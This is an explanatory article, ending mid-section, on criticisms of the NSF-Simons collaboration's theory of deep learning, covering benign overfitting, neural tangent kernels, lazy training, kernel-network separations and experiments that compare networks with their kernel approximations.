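# Criticisms and limits of the NSF-Simons Collaboration's theoretical approach to deep learning

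## What the collaboration set out to explain, and with which models

The Collaboration on the Theoretical Foundations of Deep Learning is a group of mathematicians, statisticians and computer scientists who study why neural networks work. A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called parameters, arranged in layers. Deep learning means fitting those parameters to examples, called training data, usually by gradient descent, which makes many small corrections that each lower the error a little. Engineers found most of what works by trial and error, and the theory has lagged behind. The collaboration has tried to close this gap using stylized models, which are learning systems that are simple enough to analyze exactly but should share some behaviour with real networks. Researchers disagree about how much they share. Critics have generally targeted a particular model or deep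 learning theory as a whole, rather than this group by name.

In August 2020, the US National Science Foundation (NSF) and the Simons Foundation, a private funder of mathematics and science, awarded the collaboration $10 million over five years, according to BigDATAwire's *UC Berkeley to Lead $10M NSF/Simons Foundation Project* (2020). The NSF announced that a second team, THEORINET, led from Johns Hopkins University, received the same sum. Peter Bartlett of the University of California, Berkeley, directs the collaboration. The Simons Foundation's *NSF-Simons Research Collaborations on the Mathematical and Scientific Foundations of Deep Learning* lists the other principal investigators as Emmanuel Abbé (EPFL, Lausanne), Mikhail Belkin (UC San Diego), Amit Daniely (Hebrew University), Andrea Montanari (Stanford), Alexander Rakhlin (MIT), Nathan Srebro (Toyota Technological Institute at Chicago)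 and Roman Vershynin (UC Irvine), with Bin Yu of Berkeley and Elchanan Mossel and Nike Sun of MIT as co-investigators.

The award has probably ended. Grantome's *DMS 2031883*, a copy of the NSF record, lists a budget period from 1 September 2020 to 31 August 2025. Both teams met for their fifth-year review on 25 and 26 September 2025, and the Simons Foundation's *2025 Mathematical and Scientific Foundations of Deep Learning Annual Meeting* describes each talk. In March 2026, the foundation's calendar listed no 2026 meeting of the programme. Papers still credit the grant, including *Phase Transitions for Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) and *Replica Symmetry Breaking and Algorithmic Thresholds in Empirical Risk Minimization* (2026), which could be due to an extension or to the ordinary delay between research and publication.

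Three hypotheses organize the research. The first is that overparametrization, having more parameters than are needed to fit the training data exactly, makes optimization easy because there are many ways to fit the data and gradient descent can readily find one. The second is that interpolation with implicit regularization allows generalization, which is good prediction on data the network has not seen. Interpolation means fitting every training example exactly, noise included. Implicit regularization is the training algorithm's tendency to pick a simple solution among the many that fit, even though nothing explicitly requires it to. The third hypothesis is that depth gives a network rich representations, because each layer builds on the output of the one before. The second hypothesis is surprising because statistics students learn early on that a model that fits the noise will predict badly.

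### Networks that can memorize anything

In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (2016), Zhang, Bengio and colleagues trained standard image classifiers on real data, then on a copy with every label replaced by a random one, leaving no relation between picture and label to learn. On CIFAR10, a set of 50,000 small training pictures in ten classes, a cut-down Inception network with about 1.65 million parameters reached 100% training accuracy both times. On new pictures, it scored 85.75% after training on the true labels and 9.78% after training on the random ones, about what guessing would give. On ImageNet, with about 1.28 million training pictures in 1,000 classes, a larger Inception network fitted 95.20% of the random labels without any retuning of the training settings. The CIFAR10 networks also fitted pictures of pure noise. Training on random labels took longer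 by only a small constant factor.

The network, its size and the training procedure are the same in both runs. So no quantity that depends on those alone can explain why one run predicts well and the other does not. That rules out a good deal of classical theory. Take Rademacher complexity, a standard measure of how flexible a class H of functions is:

R(H) = E[ max over h in H of (1/n) Σ σᵢ h(xᵢ) ]

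Here each σᵢ is a coin flip, +1 or −1, and the formula gives how well the best function in the class can match n coin flips. A class that can fit random labels perfectly has complexity near 1, the largest possible value, so the resulting guarantee on test error is vacuous. Uniform stability, which measures how much the trained model can change when one example changes, doesn't give a useful guarantee either, because its definition doesn't depend on the labels.

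Zhang and colleagues found that the explicit regularization practitioners add, such as weight decay (a penalty on large parameters) or random cropping of the pictures, helps networks generalize but does not explain why they do. On CIFAR10, it raised the Inception network's test accuracy from 85.75% to 89.05%. On ImageNet, removing it had a larger effect, lowering accuracy from 77.84% to 59.80%, but this was still far above the 0.1% expected by chance. The evidence is not perfectly uniform, since a small AlexNet trained with weight decay failed to fit random labels at all.

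Researchers still use the random-label test. *Memorization in image classification* (2026) reports that networks that have memorized the same random labels agree on the training examples but differ substantially on unseen inputs. Fitting the training data therefore leaves much of a network's behavior on unseen inputs undetermined, and other factors must determine it.

### A proof technique that runs out

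One response was to repair the classical tools. Most of them rest on uniform convergence, a guarantee that training error and true error lie within some ε of each other for every function in a class at once. Theorists reasoned that if the class of all networks was too big, they could restrict it to the networks that gradient descent reaches. They did this using measures such as the distance between the trained parameters and their starting values.

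In 2019 Nagarajan and Kolter, in *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning*, argued that the repair may not be possible. They trained five-layer networks on handwritten digits with growing numbers m of examples. Test error fell roughly as m^−0.43. Two published bounds on that error, one of them from a 2017 paper that Bartlett co-wrote, grew as m^0.68. A bound that gets worse with more data has missed something, however large or small it is. (With larger batches, meaning more examples per training step, the bounds behaved better.)

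They then built a case simple enough that they could prove the failure. Each input has a few signal coordinates and a huge number of noise coordinates, and its label y is +1 or −1. The signal part is 2yu, where u is a fixed vector of length 1/√m and m is the number of training examples. The noise part is a random Gaussian vector with squared length of about 32. A linear classifier starts at zero and takes one gradient step per example. Its signal weights become 2mu, and its noise weights become the sum of the training noise vectors, each multiplied by its label.

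On a training example, the signal adds 4 to the score for the right answer, and the example's own noise, now stored in the weights, adds about 32. On a fresh example, the noise is nearly perpendicular to everything stored, so it adds almost nothing. The signal then determines the answer, and the classifier generalizes. If the sign of the noise is flipped in every training example, the same classifier's score on each becomes about 4 − 32 = −28, and it gets them all wrong. Gaussian noise is symmetric, so the flipped dataset was exactly as likely to be drawn as the original.

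This makes uniform convergence bounds nearly vacuous. Such a bound can exclude a small fraction of datasets, but it must exclude the same ones for every classifier, and each classifier has a different bad dataset. Nagarajan and Kolter proved that the bound is at least 1 − ε even if the class contains only classifiers that the algorithm produces, all with test error below ε. They found the same pattern in experiments with a two-layer network separating two concentric spheres in 1,000 dimensions.

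The paper acknowledges limits to its result. The result covers two-sided bounds, which existing techniques deliver, and leaves open a hypothetical one-sided kind. It does not rule out success for networks trained with explicit regularization. An example where a technique fails also does not prove that the technique fails on ImageNet. For real networks, the paper conjectures that training finds a boundary that is simple at large scale but has many tiny fluctuations around the training points.

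Collaboration members Bartlett, Montanari and Rakhlin (2021) accept in *Deep learning*, a survey written under the award, that uniform convergence does not adequately explain how deep learning methods behave. The alternative is to find models in which one can calculate the test error of the solution that training picks, without having to bound the error over a whole class of functions.

### The stylized models

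The simplest model is linear regression with more unknowns than data points. Suppose there is one training example, with inputs (1, 2) and label 5. Any weights with w₁ + 2w₂ = 5 fit it exactly, such as (5, 0). Gradient descent from (0, 0) can only move along the direction of the input, so it stops at (1, 2), the exact fit closest to the origin. This is minimum-norm linear regression, and it is the simplest case of implicit regularization, since gradient descent finds small weights even though the loss has no term favoring them. Bartlett and others proved that benign overfitting can happen in this setting, meaning that a model can fit noisy data exactly and still predict nearly as well as possible.

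Kernel methods extend linear regression. As Zhang and colleagues point out, the minimum-norm solution is a weighted sum of the training inputs, and the weights depend on the inputs only through their dot products. The same algebra works with any other similarity measure k(x, x′) in place of the dot product. The prediction at a new point x is Σ αᵢ k(xᵢ, x), where the coefficients α solve the linear system Kα = y and K is the table of similarities between training points. The prediction can be a very curved function of x, but it is still linear in a set of features that k fixes in advance.

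Kernel machines can fit their training data exactly and still predict well, which is a large part of their appeal. Without regularization, Zhang and colleagues got 1.2% test error on handwritten digits by solving one linear system, and 0.6% after passing the images through a standard wavelet filter. They also noted that the norm of the solution rose from about 220 to 390 with the filter, even though the error halved, so choosing the kernel with the smaller norm does not guarantee better predictions. They called the smallest-norm explanation "only a very small piece of the generalization story".

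To connect kernels to networks, replace the network by its first-order approximation. Write f(x; θ) for the output of a network with parameters θ, and θ₀ for the parameters before training. Then for θ near θ₀,

f(x; θ) ≈ f(x; θ₀) + ∇f(x; θ₀)·(θ − θ₀)

where ∇f is the list of rates at which the output changes as each parameter changes. The right-hand side may be wildly nonlinear in x, but it is linear in θ. So it is a kernel method, with features ∇f(x; θ₀) and similarity k(x, x′) = ∇f(x; θ₀)·∇f(x′; θ₀). That similarity is the neural tangent kernel, or NTK, which Arthur Jacot and colleagues introduced in 2018.

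An approximation around the starting point is only useful if training stays near it. With a suitable scaling of the parameters, training does stay near it in the infinite-width limit, where the number of neurons in each layer grows without bound. There are so many neurons that each has to change only slightly. Communications of the ACM reports Jacot's result that, for infinitely wide networks, the kernel does not depend on the training data and does not change during training. This reduces a hard nonconvex problem to linear algebra.

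This kind of training, in which the internal features barely change, is in the lazy regime. The alternative is feature learning, in which those features change in response to the data. A toy model with two parameters, f(x) = u₁²x₁ + u₂²x₂, shows the difference. Its tangent kernel is 4(u₁²x₁x₁′ + u₂²x₂x₂′), so u₁² and u₂² set how much each input counts in the kernel's measure of similarity between two points. Suppose fitting the data requires raising the coefficient of x₁ by 1 and leaving the coefficient of x₂ unchanged.

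- Start at u₁ = u₂ = 10. The coefficient of x₁ goes from 100 to 101, and the two inputs count almost equally, just as before. The model has fitted the data lazily.
- Start at u₁ = u₂ = 0.1. The coefficient goes from 0.01 to 1.01, and x₁ now counts 101 times as much as x₂. The model has found out which input matters.

The function moved by the same amount in both cases, and only the scale of the starting point differs. Jacot likewise mentions that a large spread of initial parameters may put a network in the NTK regime. A kernel with features fixed in advance can never do what the model does when it starts from a small scale, and this is the main reason for doubting that kernels fully explain deep learning.

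### Why start with kernels

Belkin has made the boldest case for starting with kernel machines. They are simpler than networks, he told Communications of the ACM, and anyone who cannot understand them "cannot understand neural networks". Belkin and colleagues had found that test error peaks when a model is just large enough to fit its data, then falls again as the model grows. Montanari regards the generality of this pattern as the important discovery: "It's not limited to neural networks." The problem with bounds also appears in kernels. Nagarajan and Kolter credit Belkin and colleagues with observing in 2018 that the norms in kernel bounds grow with the amount of data when the labels are noisy. Neither depth nor learned features can be essential to a puzzle that appears in a model without them.

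That seems right, but understanding kernels could be necessary without being anywhere near sufficient. Belkin went further and suggested that "maybe" kernels can represent the interesting things about networks. Montanari, a member of the same collaboration, replied in the same article that it is "very easy" to construct examples where networks work well and no kernel method does. Boaz Barak, a Harvard computer scientist, argued that an explanation of deep learning has to go beyond kernels because networks learn their features from data. Belkin accepts the theorems about what networks can compute and kernels cannot, but says they do not show that real networks compute those things, which is a question for experiment.

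The best-known complaint against the whole approach is that theorists search where the light is, meaning that they study what is easiest to analyse. It is usually attributed to Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, and the wording does come from him, but he was criticising something else. In late 2017 the researcher Ali Rahimi used an award speech to call machine learning "alchemy", a collection of tricks that work but that few people understand. In his reply, preserved as *Yann Response*, LeCun wrote that sticking to methods because they allow theory, while ignoring others that work better, is "akin to looking for your lost car keys under the street light". He was objecting that researchers had dropped neural networks for more than ten years in favour of methods with guarantees, including kernel-style "template matching". He also granted that the field needs a better understanding of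 its methods. *Looking for car keys under the streetlight* (2018), a blog post on the exchange, called LeCun "very right" in one sense.

So LeCun was objecting to the choice of tools for practical work. Others later applied the objection to theory. For example, NYU Tandon's *Foundations of Deep Learning* (2022), a set of course notes, cites LeCun for the "streetlight effect" when discussing the gap between what theory can establish and how networks behave. The notes still defend theory, arguing that precise questions can settle why some aspects of networks work and what is possible at all.

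In this later form, the objection does apply to the collaboration's models, but it succeeds only where results from those models fail to carry over to deep networks. The group studies simple models because it believes the results do carry over, and nobody in it proposes to replace networks with linear regression. Some researchers have also moved beyond these models. According to the Simons Foundation's record of the 2025 meeting, Bartlett spoke about the bias of gradient descent in a general family of deep networks, and Rong Ge of THEORINET presented a model in which training moves from feature learning into an NTK phase that memorizes the noise. Srebro's talk, however, was about two-layer networks with a random, frozen first layer, which are closely related to the "1957-style random feature methods" that LeCun had dismissed.

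## What the theorems establish and where their assumptions stop

The collaboration's account of benign overfitting rests on a theorem about minimum-norm linear regression, the simplest of these models. Bartlett, Long and colleagues proved it in *Benign Overfitting in Linear Regression* (2019), a year before the award. They compared the model's error with that of the best linear predictor and found that overfitting is benign, roughly, when the inputs have enough unimportant directions to absorb the noise.

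### Where linear regression hides the noise

Inputs vary a lot in some directions and very little in others, with variances λ₁ ≥ λ₂ ≥ … along the principal directions. The interpolating predictor then splits into a simple part, which uses the few high-variance directions to make the useful predictions, and a spiky part, which uses the many low-variance directions to reproduce the noise in each training label. As in Nagarajan and Kolter's example, the stored noise hardly affects the prediction on a new input. The members' 2021 survey, *Deep learning*, finds this split in every case it reviews where interpolation predicts well.

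Two "effective ranks" measure how much room there is for the noise once the k largest directions are set aside:

r_k = (Σ_{i>k} λᵢ) / λ_{k+1}  and  R_k = (Σ_{i>k} λᵢ)² / Σ_{i>k} λᵢ²

If the remaining variances are all equal, both ranks are just the number of remaining directions. Let n be the number of training examples and σ² the variance of the label noise, and let k* be the smallest k for which r_k is at least bn, where b is a constant greater than 1. If k* is a small enough fraction of n, the extra error that the noise causes is, up to constants,

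σ² (k*/n + n/R), with R taken at k*.

The first term is the ordinary price of estimating k* quantities from n examples. The second is the price of the hidden noise.

Suppose there are 1,000 examples, ten directions with variance 1 and a million with variance 0.00001. The small variances add up to 10. So r_k is at most 20 for k below 10 and jumps to 1,000,000 at k = 10, which makes k* = 10. The first term is 10/1,000 = 0.01. R is 10²/(1,000,000 × 0.00001²) = 1,000,000, so the second term is 1,000/1,000,000 = 0.001. The predictor has memorized all of the noise, which adds about 0.011σ² to its error.

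A rough calculation shows where the 0.001 comes from. An example's small components have a total squared length of about 10, so fitting noise ε in its label takes a coefficient of about ε/10 on that example. On a fresh input, this coefficient multiplies the dot product of the two inputs' small components, which has variance 1,000,000 × 0.00001² = 0.0001. The variances from 1,000 examples add up to 1,000 × σ²/100 × 0.0001 = 0.001σ².

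With only 2,000 small directions, R falls to 2,000 and the second term alone is 0.5σ². Even this assumes that b is at most 2. If b is larger, no k qualifies, and the theorem shows only that the expected extra error is at least a constant fraction of σ². So the unimportant directions must greatly outnumber the examples, which is a stronger requirement than having more parameters than examples.

The figure of 0.011σ² also excludes any distortion of the true signal, which the theorem bounds separately. In this example, that bound is a constant times about 0.14 (√(20/1,000)) times the squared length of the true weights, a much weaker guarantee than the one for the noise.

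### What the inputs have to look like

The proof assumes that each input is a linear transformation of independent random components with light tails, and that the noise averages to zero for every input. Bartlett and colleagues acknowledge that the features of a neural tangent kernel, which are all computed from the same input, violate the independence assumption. Their theorem therefore does not directly apply even to infinitely wide networks in the lazy regime, a setting they call "somewhat unrealistic". They list extending the theorem to deep networks as an important open problem.

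Later work has relaxed some of these assumptions. *Benign Overfitting for General Norms and Distributions* (2026) treats predictors that minimize other norms, on data that need not be Gaussian, and recovers the 2019 criteria for the Euclidean norm. But for the predictor with the smallest sum of absolute weights, it reports that Gaussian and non-Gaussian data can behave very differently. This matters for networks because, outside the lazy regime, gradient descent can favor solutions that are small in a norm very different from the Euclidean one.

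The variances also have to shrink at the right speed. For a fixed distribution in infinitely many dimensions, Bartlett and colleagues considered variances of the form k^−α ln^−β(k+1) and found benign overfitting only when α is exactly 1 and β is greater than 1, which rules out variances that shrink as k^−1.1. Benign overfitting is much more robust when the dimension is finite but grows faster than the number of examples, and Bartlett and colleagues regard this as the typical case. However, a real task usually has a fixed dimension, and engineers collect more data for it.

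### Real networks pay for the noise they fit

*Benign, Tempered, or Catastrophic* (Mallinar, Simon and colleagues, 2022) studies that more realistic case. Belkin is a co-author, so this criticism comes partly from inside the collaboration. The paper classifies a learning method by what happens to its test error as data accumulates in a fixed dimension. The method is benign if the error approaches the best possible value, tempered if the error settles above that value, and catastrophic if the error grows without bound or, in classification, rises to chance.

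When a kernel method interpolates, its error depends on how fast the kernel's eigenvalues (the counterparts of the variances above) decay. If they fall as i^−α with α > 1, the squared error tends to ασ², where σ² is the noise variance and the lowest achievable error. The neural tangent kernel of a network with ReLU neurons, which output zero for negative inputs, has α = 1 + 1/d for data in d dimensions. Its extra error is therefore about σ²/d, or 10% of the noise variance in ten dimensions and 0.1% in a thousand. The Gaussian kernel's eigenvalues fall faster than any power, so its overfitting is catastrophic. The derivation uses an approximation from statistical physics that is not fully rigorous, but it matched the accompanying experiments well. Applied to the two regressions above, the approximation gives extra errors of 0.011σ² and 1.0σ².

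To test real networks, they then sorted CIFAR10 into animals and vehicles, flipped a fraction of the training labels, and trained a large residual network until it fitted every label, including the flipped ones. Test error rose with the fraction flipped, and this increase persisted as the training set grew. In their classification experiments generally, test error approached a straight line with a slope of about one, so flipping 10% of the labels would lower accuracy by roughly 10 percentage points. A three-layer network could not learn a constant function on a ten-dimensional sphere once they added slight label noise.

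Networks did much better when training stopped early. In an experiment with noisy regression data, the network's error came close to the best possible early in training, then rose as the network began to fit the noise.

These results narrow what the linear theorem can explain. The theorem shows that memorizing noise can be harmless, but it was harmful in the networks Mallinar and colleagues trained. The kernel penalty shrinks as 1/d, so a defender of the theorem could argue that it matters less for real inputs, which have many dimensions. The slope of one in the image experiments weakens this argument, although Mallinar and colleagues suspect that classification is more sensitive to noise than regression. They used datasets of at most moderate size and leave open whether interpolating networks are benign on some other task.

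### What a kernel cannot learn

A predictor has to learn the target as well as cope with noise. *Linearized two-layers neural networks in high dimension* (Ghorbani, Mei, Montanari and colleagues, 2019) proves a severe limit on how much of the target the collaboration's own models can learn. The result applies to inputs spread uniformly over a sphere in d dimensions and kernels that do not change when the sphere is rotated. If the number of examples lies between d^ℓ and d^(ℓ+1), and not too close to either end, such a kernel learns at most the part of the target that a polynomial of degree ℓ can express. The rest of the target acts as noise.

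When d = 1,000, the kernel needs on the order of a billion examples to learn the target x₁³ − 3x₁, even though the target depends on only one variable. Subtracting 3x₁ makes the target almost uncorrelated with every linear or quadratic function of the inputs. The kernel can fit only linear functions with 100,000 examples and can also fit quadratics with 100 million, so in both cases it does no better than a constant guess.

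The reason is that the kernel treats all directions alike. It cannot favor x₁, so it must in effect estimate all of the cubic patterns in d = 1,000 variables, about d³/6 or 167 million of them. Adding layers doesn't help, because the neural tangent kernel of a deep fully connected network with the usual Gaussian initialization has the same symmetry.

The effect also appeared in simulations with finite networks. Ghorbani and colleagues fitted a quadratic target with a model whose first layer was random and frozen, and a cubic target with a linearized network. Neither model did better than a constant guess, and the researchers called the results "somewhat disappointing". Gradient descent on a single neuron can efficiently learn a target that is itself a single neuron, but linearized models with polynomially many neurons retain some error. This comparison matters more than one about what networks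 can represent, because it concerns what networks learn in training.

Emmanuel Abbé, Enric Boix-Adserà and Theodor Misiakiewicz extended the contrast in *The merged-staircase property* (2022). Their inputs are d independent coin flips, each +1 or −1, and a typical target is x₁ + x₁x₂ + x₁x₂x₃. The term x₁x₂x₃ is one of about d³/6 possible triple products, so the number of examples a kernel needs again grows in proportion to d³. A two-layer network can learn such targets from a number of examples proportional to d, by learning one variable at a time. Of the individual inputs, only x₁ correlates with the label, so the neurons pick it up first. Once they respond to x₁, the term x₁x₂ produces a gradient that points to x₂, and the network then picks up x₃ in the same way.

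If the target is x₁x₂x₃ alone, there is no first step, and the network cannot learn it from that few examples. So feature learning helps when the target has intermediate steps that training can find. The proof also assumes that the target depends on a small, fixed number of coordinates and that the network is very wide with a particular scaling. Its general positive result covers almost all, but not all, choices of coefficients.

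How far these separations apply to real data depends mostly on the inputs. Uniform points on a sphere have no structure that a kernel could exploit. The survey *Deep learning* points out that if the inputs lie in a subspace of d₀ dimensions, then d₀ replaces d. With d₀ = 20, the billion examples become about 8,000. A kernel could therefore do well on images if they have few effective dimensions, but no theorem about spheres can establish whether they do.

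In *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) count complex data among the main obstacles to a theory, because it has "defied simple characterization". They still defend solvable models, which they compare to the harmonic oscillator and the hydrogen atom in physics. They add that a good theory has to state where it stops applying, and for kernels the results on polynomial degree partly establish that limit.

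### Depth, and the conditions for laziness

None of these results support the collaboration's third hypothesis, that depth produces rich representations. The survey *Deep learning* acknowledges that none of the results it reviews is evidence that increasing depth improves optimization or generalization. Its authors think depth probably matters for expressing natural functions compactly, a subject the survey does not cover.

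The first hypothesis is that overparametrization makes optimization easy. They also acknowledge that "a satisfactory theory of this phenomenon is still lacking" outside the linear regime, which is their name for the lazy regime. For a two-layer network with a standard scaling, the theorems that guarantee this regime require the number of parameters to be large compared with n², where n is the number of training examples. CIFAR10 has 50,000 training images, so n² is 2.5 billion, while the network that Zhang and colleagues trained on them had about 1.65 million parameters.

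The proof that the network and its linear approximation also agree on new data requires far more than n⁵/d⁴ neurons, where n is the number of training pictures and d is the number of values in each. For 50,000 pictures of 3,072 values each, that threshold is about 3.5 billion neurons. The researchers who proved the result do not expect the condition to be tight, so smaller networks fall outside the proof but may still be in the lazy regime.

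Whether a network trains lazily depends on its output scale as well as its width. Even a modestly overparametrized network trains lazily if the output scale is large enough and the output starts at zero, but with a small output scale the weights move substantially even in an infinitely wide network. The survey calls this infinite-width case the mean-field limit and describes it as "perhaps more realistic". The kernel changes during training in this limit, so the explanation of generalization that relies on a fixed kernel doesn't apply.

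Some later work does find a benefit of depth. *The Computational Advantage of Depth* (2025) studies targets built in stages, whose output depends on about √d intermediate features of the input. Once a two-layer network has found these features, it can fit a cubic function of them with about d^1.5 examples, or roughly 32,000 when d = 1,000. A three-layer network can then compress the features into a single number. The 2021 survey lacked this kind of result, although the target's layered structure suits a deep network.

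### A theorem about deep networks that takes very long to come true

Bartlett has since worked on deep networks directly. Earlier theory had mostly covered homogeneous networks, in which scaling every parameter by a factor *a* scales the output by *a*^M for some fixed M. Many modern networks are not homogeneous, for example because they use residual connections, which add a layer's input back to its output. *On the Implicit Bias in Deep-Learning Algorithms* (2022) described non-homogeneous networks as "currently not well-understood".

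In *Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent for Non-Homogeneous Deep Networks* (2025), Cai, Zhou and colleagues, with Bartlett as senior author, extended the theory to networks that are nearly homogeneous when their parameters are large. They considered classification with the exponential loss, which never reaches zero, so the parameters grow without bound. They proved that the direction of the parameters still converges, and that the limit satisfies the first-order conditions for maximizing the margin. The margin measures how confidently the network classifies its hardest training example, relative to the size of its parameters.

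Three things limit what this explains. First-order conditions do not guarantee the maximum margin, as the 2022 survey of implicit bias had already warned for homogeneous networks. The theorem also starts late, when the training loss is already below 1/n and lower still if the network is far from homogeneous. By then the network classifies every training example correctly. (For one two-layer residual network, the authors did prove that training gets to this point.)

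The third limit is speed. The size of the parameters grows only as (log t)^(1/M), where t is training time. If M = 3, doubling the size reached at t = 1,000 requires log t to grow eightfold, to t = 10²⁴, which is longer than anyone trains. The guaranteed accuracy of the theorem's approximation to the margin improves at a similar rate.

Bartlett drew much the same conclusion at the collaboration's 2025 meeting. According to the Simons Foundation, he said that behavior before convergence matters because convergence is logarithmic, and he described overparametrized problems where stopping early gives better results than the final solution. This fits what Mallinar and colleagues saw in their networks. It also casts doubt on the second hypothesis. If the best predictor appears before the network has fitted the noise, then a network that interpolates can still generalize well, though less well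 than it could have, and interpolation does not help explain why.

### Wilson's objection from the other side

Andrew Gordon Wilson of New York University thinks theorists have exaggerated how mysterious deep learning is. In an interview for *Perspectives on the State and Future of Deep Learning* (Goldblum, Anandkumar et al., 2023), he said that almost everything people call mysterious about deep learning also occurs in classical models, and that linear models reproduce double descent exactly. In *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (2025), he wrote that "understanding deep learning does not require rethinking generalization, and it never did".

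Wilson's simplest example is a polynomial of degree 150 with a penalty that grows with the degree of each term. It fits simple data with its low-order terms, but can also fit pure noise perfectly. He calls this a soft inductive bias, meaning the model can represent anything but tends toward simple solutions.

He also argues that older theory already covers such models. If a trained classifier compresses to C bits, then with probability at least 1 − δ,

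test error ≤ training error + √[(C ln 2 + 2 ln C + ln(1/δ)) / 2n]

Suppose n = 50,000 and δ = 0.05. A network that compresses to one kilobyte, or 8,000 bits, has a test error at most 24 percentage points above its training error. If the 1.65 million parameters of the earlier network each took 32 bits, the same formula would allow a gap of 1,900 points, which guarantees nothing. The bound is therefore useful only when the network compresses well. A network that has memorized random labels should compress badly, so the bound can distinguish it from one that has learned something, which Rademacher complexity cannot do. Wilson cites a related bound that guarantees at most 16.6% error on CIFAR10 for a network with millions of parameters.

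This is a good answer to the claim that no existing theory could account for overparametrized models, but it is a less complete explanation of why these models generalize. The bound applies to a network after someone has trained and compressed it, and Wilson calls it an open question why larger networks seem more likely to reach compressible solutions. He suspects that such solutions take up more of the parameter space, and he cites experiments in which networks found by drawing random parameters until some fit the data generalized about as well as networks trained in the ordinary way. If that result holds for large networks, gradient descent matters less than the collaboration's second hypothesis suggests.

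Wilson also uses "benign overfitting" more loosely than Bartlett does. In one of his examples, a kernel-type model fits CIFAR10 with some labels altered and still predicts reasonably well, but its accuracy falls steadily as more labels are altered. Under the definitions of Mallinar and colleagues, this looks more like tempered overfitting.

The separation results are compatible with Wilson's argument. He claims that linear models reproduce the puzzles about overfitting, and the theorems of Bartlett and others support him there. He also grants that representation learning is relatively distinctive of neural networks, and this is where the cubic and staircase examples separate networks from kernels. In the same set of interviews, the machine-learning researcher Zachary Lipton called direct comparisons with the older models "deeply misleading", because those models succeeded on complex tasks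 only after people had designed good features by hand, and nobody had a satisfying theory of that step either. For the cubic target, linear regression needs only a handful of examples if someone supplies x₁³ − 3x₁ as a feature, whereas a kernel that has to treat all directions alike needs about a billion.

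## Experiments that compare real networks with their kernel approximations

Since about 2018, researchers have run experiments to test whether kernels fall as far behind networks on photographs or text as they do on the cubic target. In most of these experiments, they train a network in the usual way, train its kernel approximation on the same data, and compare the two on new examples.

### Making a network lazy on purpose

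Chizat, Oyallon and Bach (2018), in *On Lazy Training in Differentiable Programming*, used a large output scale to make finite networks lazy. They subtract the network's initial output, so that it starts at zero, and multiply what is left by a number α. When α is 1,000, the underlying network has to change by only a thousandth as much to match the labels, so its weights barely move. For squared error, training is lazy when

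κ = (distance to the labels) × (curvature) / (slope)²

is much smaller than 1. The slope and curvature are the sizes of the first and second derivatives of the output with respect to the parameters. Multiplying the output by α multiplies the curvature by α and the squared slope by α², so κ shrinks in proportion to 1/α.

They then trained VGG-11, a standard image classifier, on CIFAR-10 with α set to successive powers of ten, up to ten million. Test accuracy fell as α grew and then levelled off, as expected once the network becomes linear in its parameters. To see whether width would improve the lazy networks' accuracy, they also tried versions with seven or eight times as many channels, the convolutional counterpart of neurons. The linearized VGG-11 scored 61.7%, against 89.7% for the ordinary version, and a linearized residual network scored 56.7%, against 91.0%. Linear methods built on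 other fixed features had already reached 82.3% and 84.2%.

These gaps probably exaggerate the weakness of kernels, because the experiment partly measured how hard a linearized network is to train. The linearized networks reached only 61.0% and 55.0% accuracy on their training data, although they had more than enough parameters to fit all of it. Chizat and colleagues attribute this to poor conditioning, meaning gradient descent makes very slow progress in some directions.

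### The infinitely wide network, computed exactly

Arora, Du and colleagues (2019), in *On Exact Computation with an Infinitely Wide Neural Net*, got around this problem by finding an efficient way to compute the tangent kernel of an infinitely wide convolutional network exactly. They then solved the linear system directly. On CIFAR-10, they compared the kernel with 1,024-channel finite networks of the same design, without data augmentation or other common aids. Some designs average each channel over the whole image before the final layer. The test accuracies were as follows.

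| Layers | Plain network | Plain kernel | Network with averaging | Kernel with averaging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 59.97% | 64.47% | 63.81% | 70.47% |
| 4 | 60.20% | 65.52% | 80.93% | 75.93% |
| 6 | 64.11% | 66.03% | 83.75% | 76.73% |
| 11 | 69.48% | 65.90% | 82.92% | 77.43% |
| 21 | 75.57% | 64.09% | 83.30% | 77.08% |

The best kernel reached 77.43% accuracy, about 10 points above the previous record for a fixed kernel of this type. Kernels also beat some of the shallow networks, although the plain three-layer network never fit its training data. Networks with averaging and at least four layers outperformed the kernels by 5 to 7 points.

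In the plain designs, going from 3 to 21 layers raised the network's accuracy by almost 16 points but slightly lowered that of its infinite-width kernel. Because the network becomes exactly this kernel at infinite width under this scaling, Arora and colleagues inferred that finite width has benefits and that theory confined to the NTK regime probably cannot fully explain the success of networks.

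### How fast the error falls

A defender of kernels could reply that 77% is most of 83%. Vyas, Bansal and Nakkiran (2022), in *Limitations of the NTK for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning*, thought such comparisons settle little, because the ranking of two methods can flip with the size of the dataset or the training settings. They measured how fast test error falls as the number of examples n grows, fitting it to a power law, n^−β. (The collaboration's own award helped fund Nakkiran's work, so this is another criticism from close to home.)

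The main task was telling dogs from horses in realistic computer-generated pictures. The exponent β was 0.307 for the network, 0.213 for its infinite-width kernel and 0.185 for the kernel of the finite network before training. At those rates, halving the error takes about 10 times as much data for the network, 26 times for the infinite-width kernel and 42 times for the finite kernel. The network's advantage therefore grows with the dataset. It also persisted under large changes in the setup. Networks with 16 and 1,024 channels in the first layer had exponents of 0.276 and 0.279, and cutting the learning rate tenfold gave 0.262.

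With the number of examples fixed, widening the network first improved its accuracy, then lowered it toward the kernel's. The accuracy must eventually approach the kernel's because Vyas and colleagues chose the scaling under which an infinitely wide network becomes a kernel method.

They also found that the network behaved like its initial kernel for only about 140 batches, or half a pass through the data. After that, the kernel kept improving until training was nearly over. When they took the kernel from a network trained on n examples and refitted it to the same examples, it predicted about as well as the network. So a kernel can describe the finished network, but only after training has shaped that kernel. When they froze kernels learned from 16,000 or 64,000 examples and used more data only for the final fit, the exponents were just 0.103 and 0.097. To match the network's rate, the features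 have to keep improving as the data grows.

These results all come from low-resolution tasks with two classes, and Vyas and colleagues do not claim that they hold for every dataset. They also compared each network only with its own tangent kernel, so a different kernel might do better.

### Do the predictions hold at practical widths?

Kernel theory also predicts practical benefits for engineering. Wenger, Dangel and Kristiadi tested several of these predictions in *On the Disconnect Between Theory and Practice of Neural Networks* (2023).

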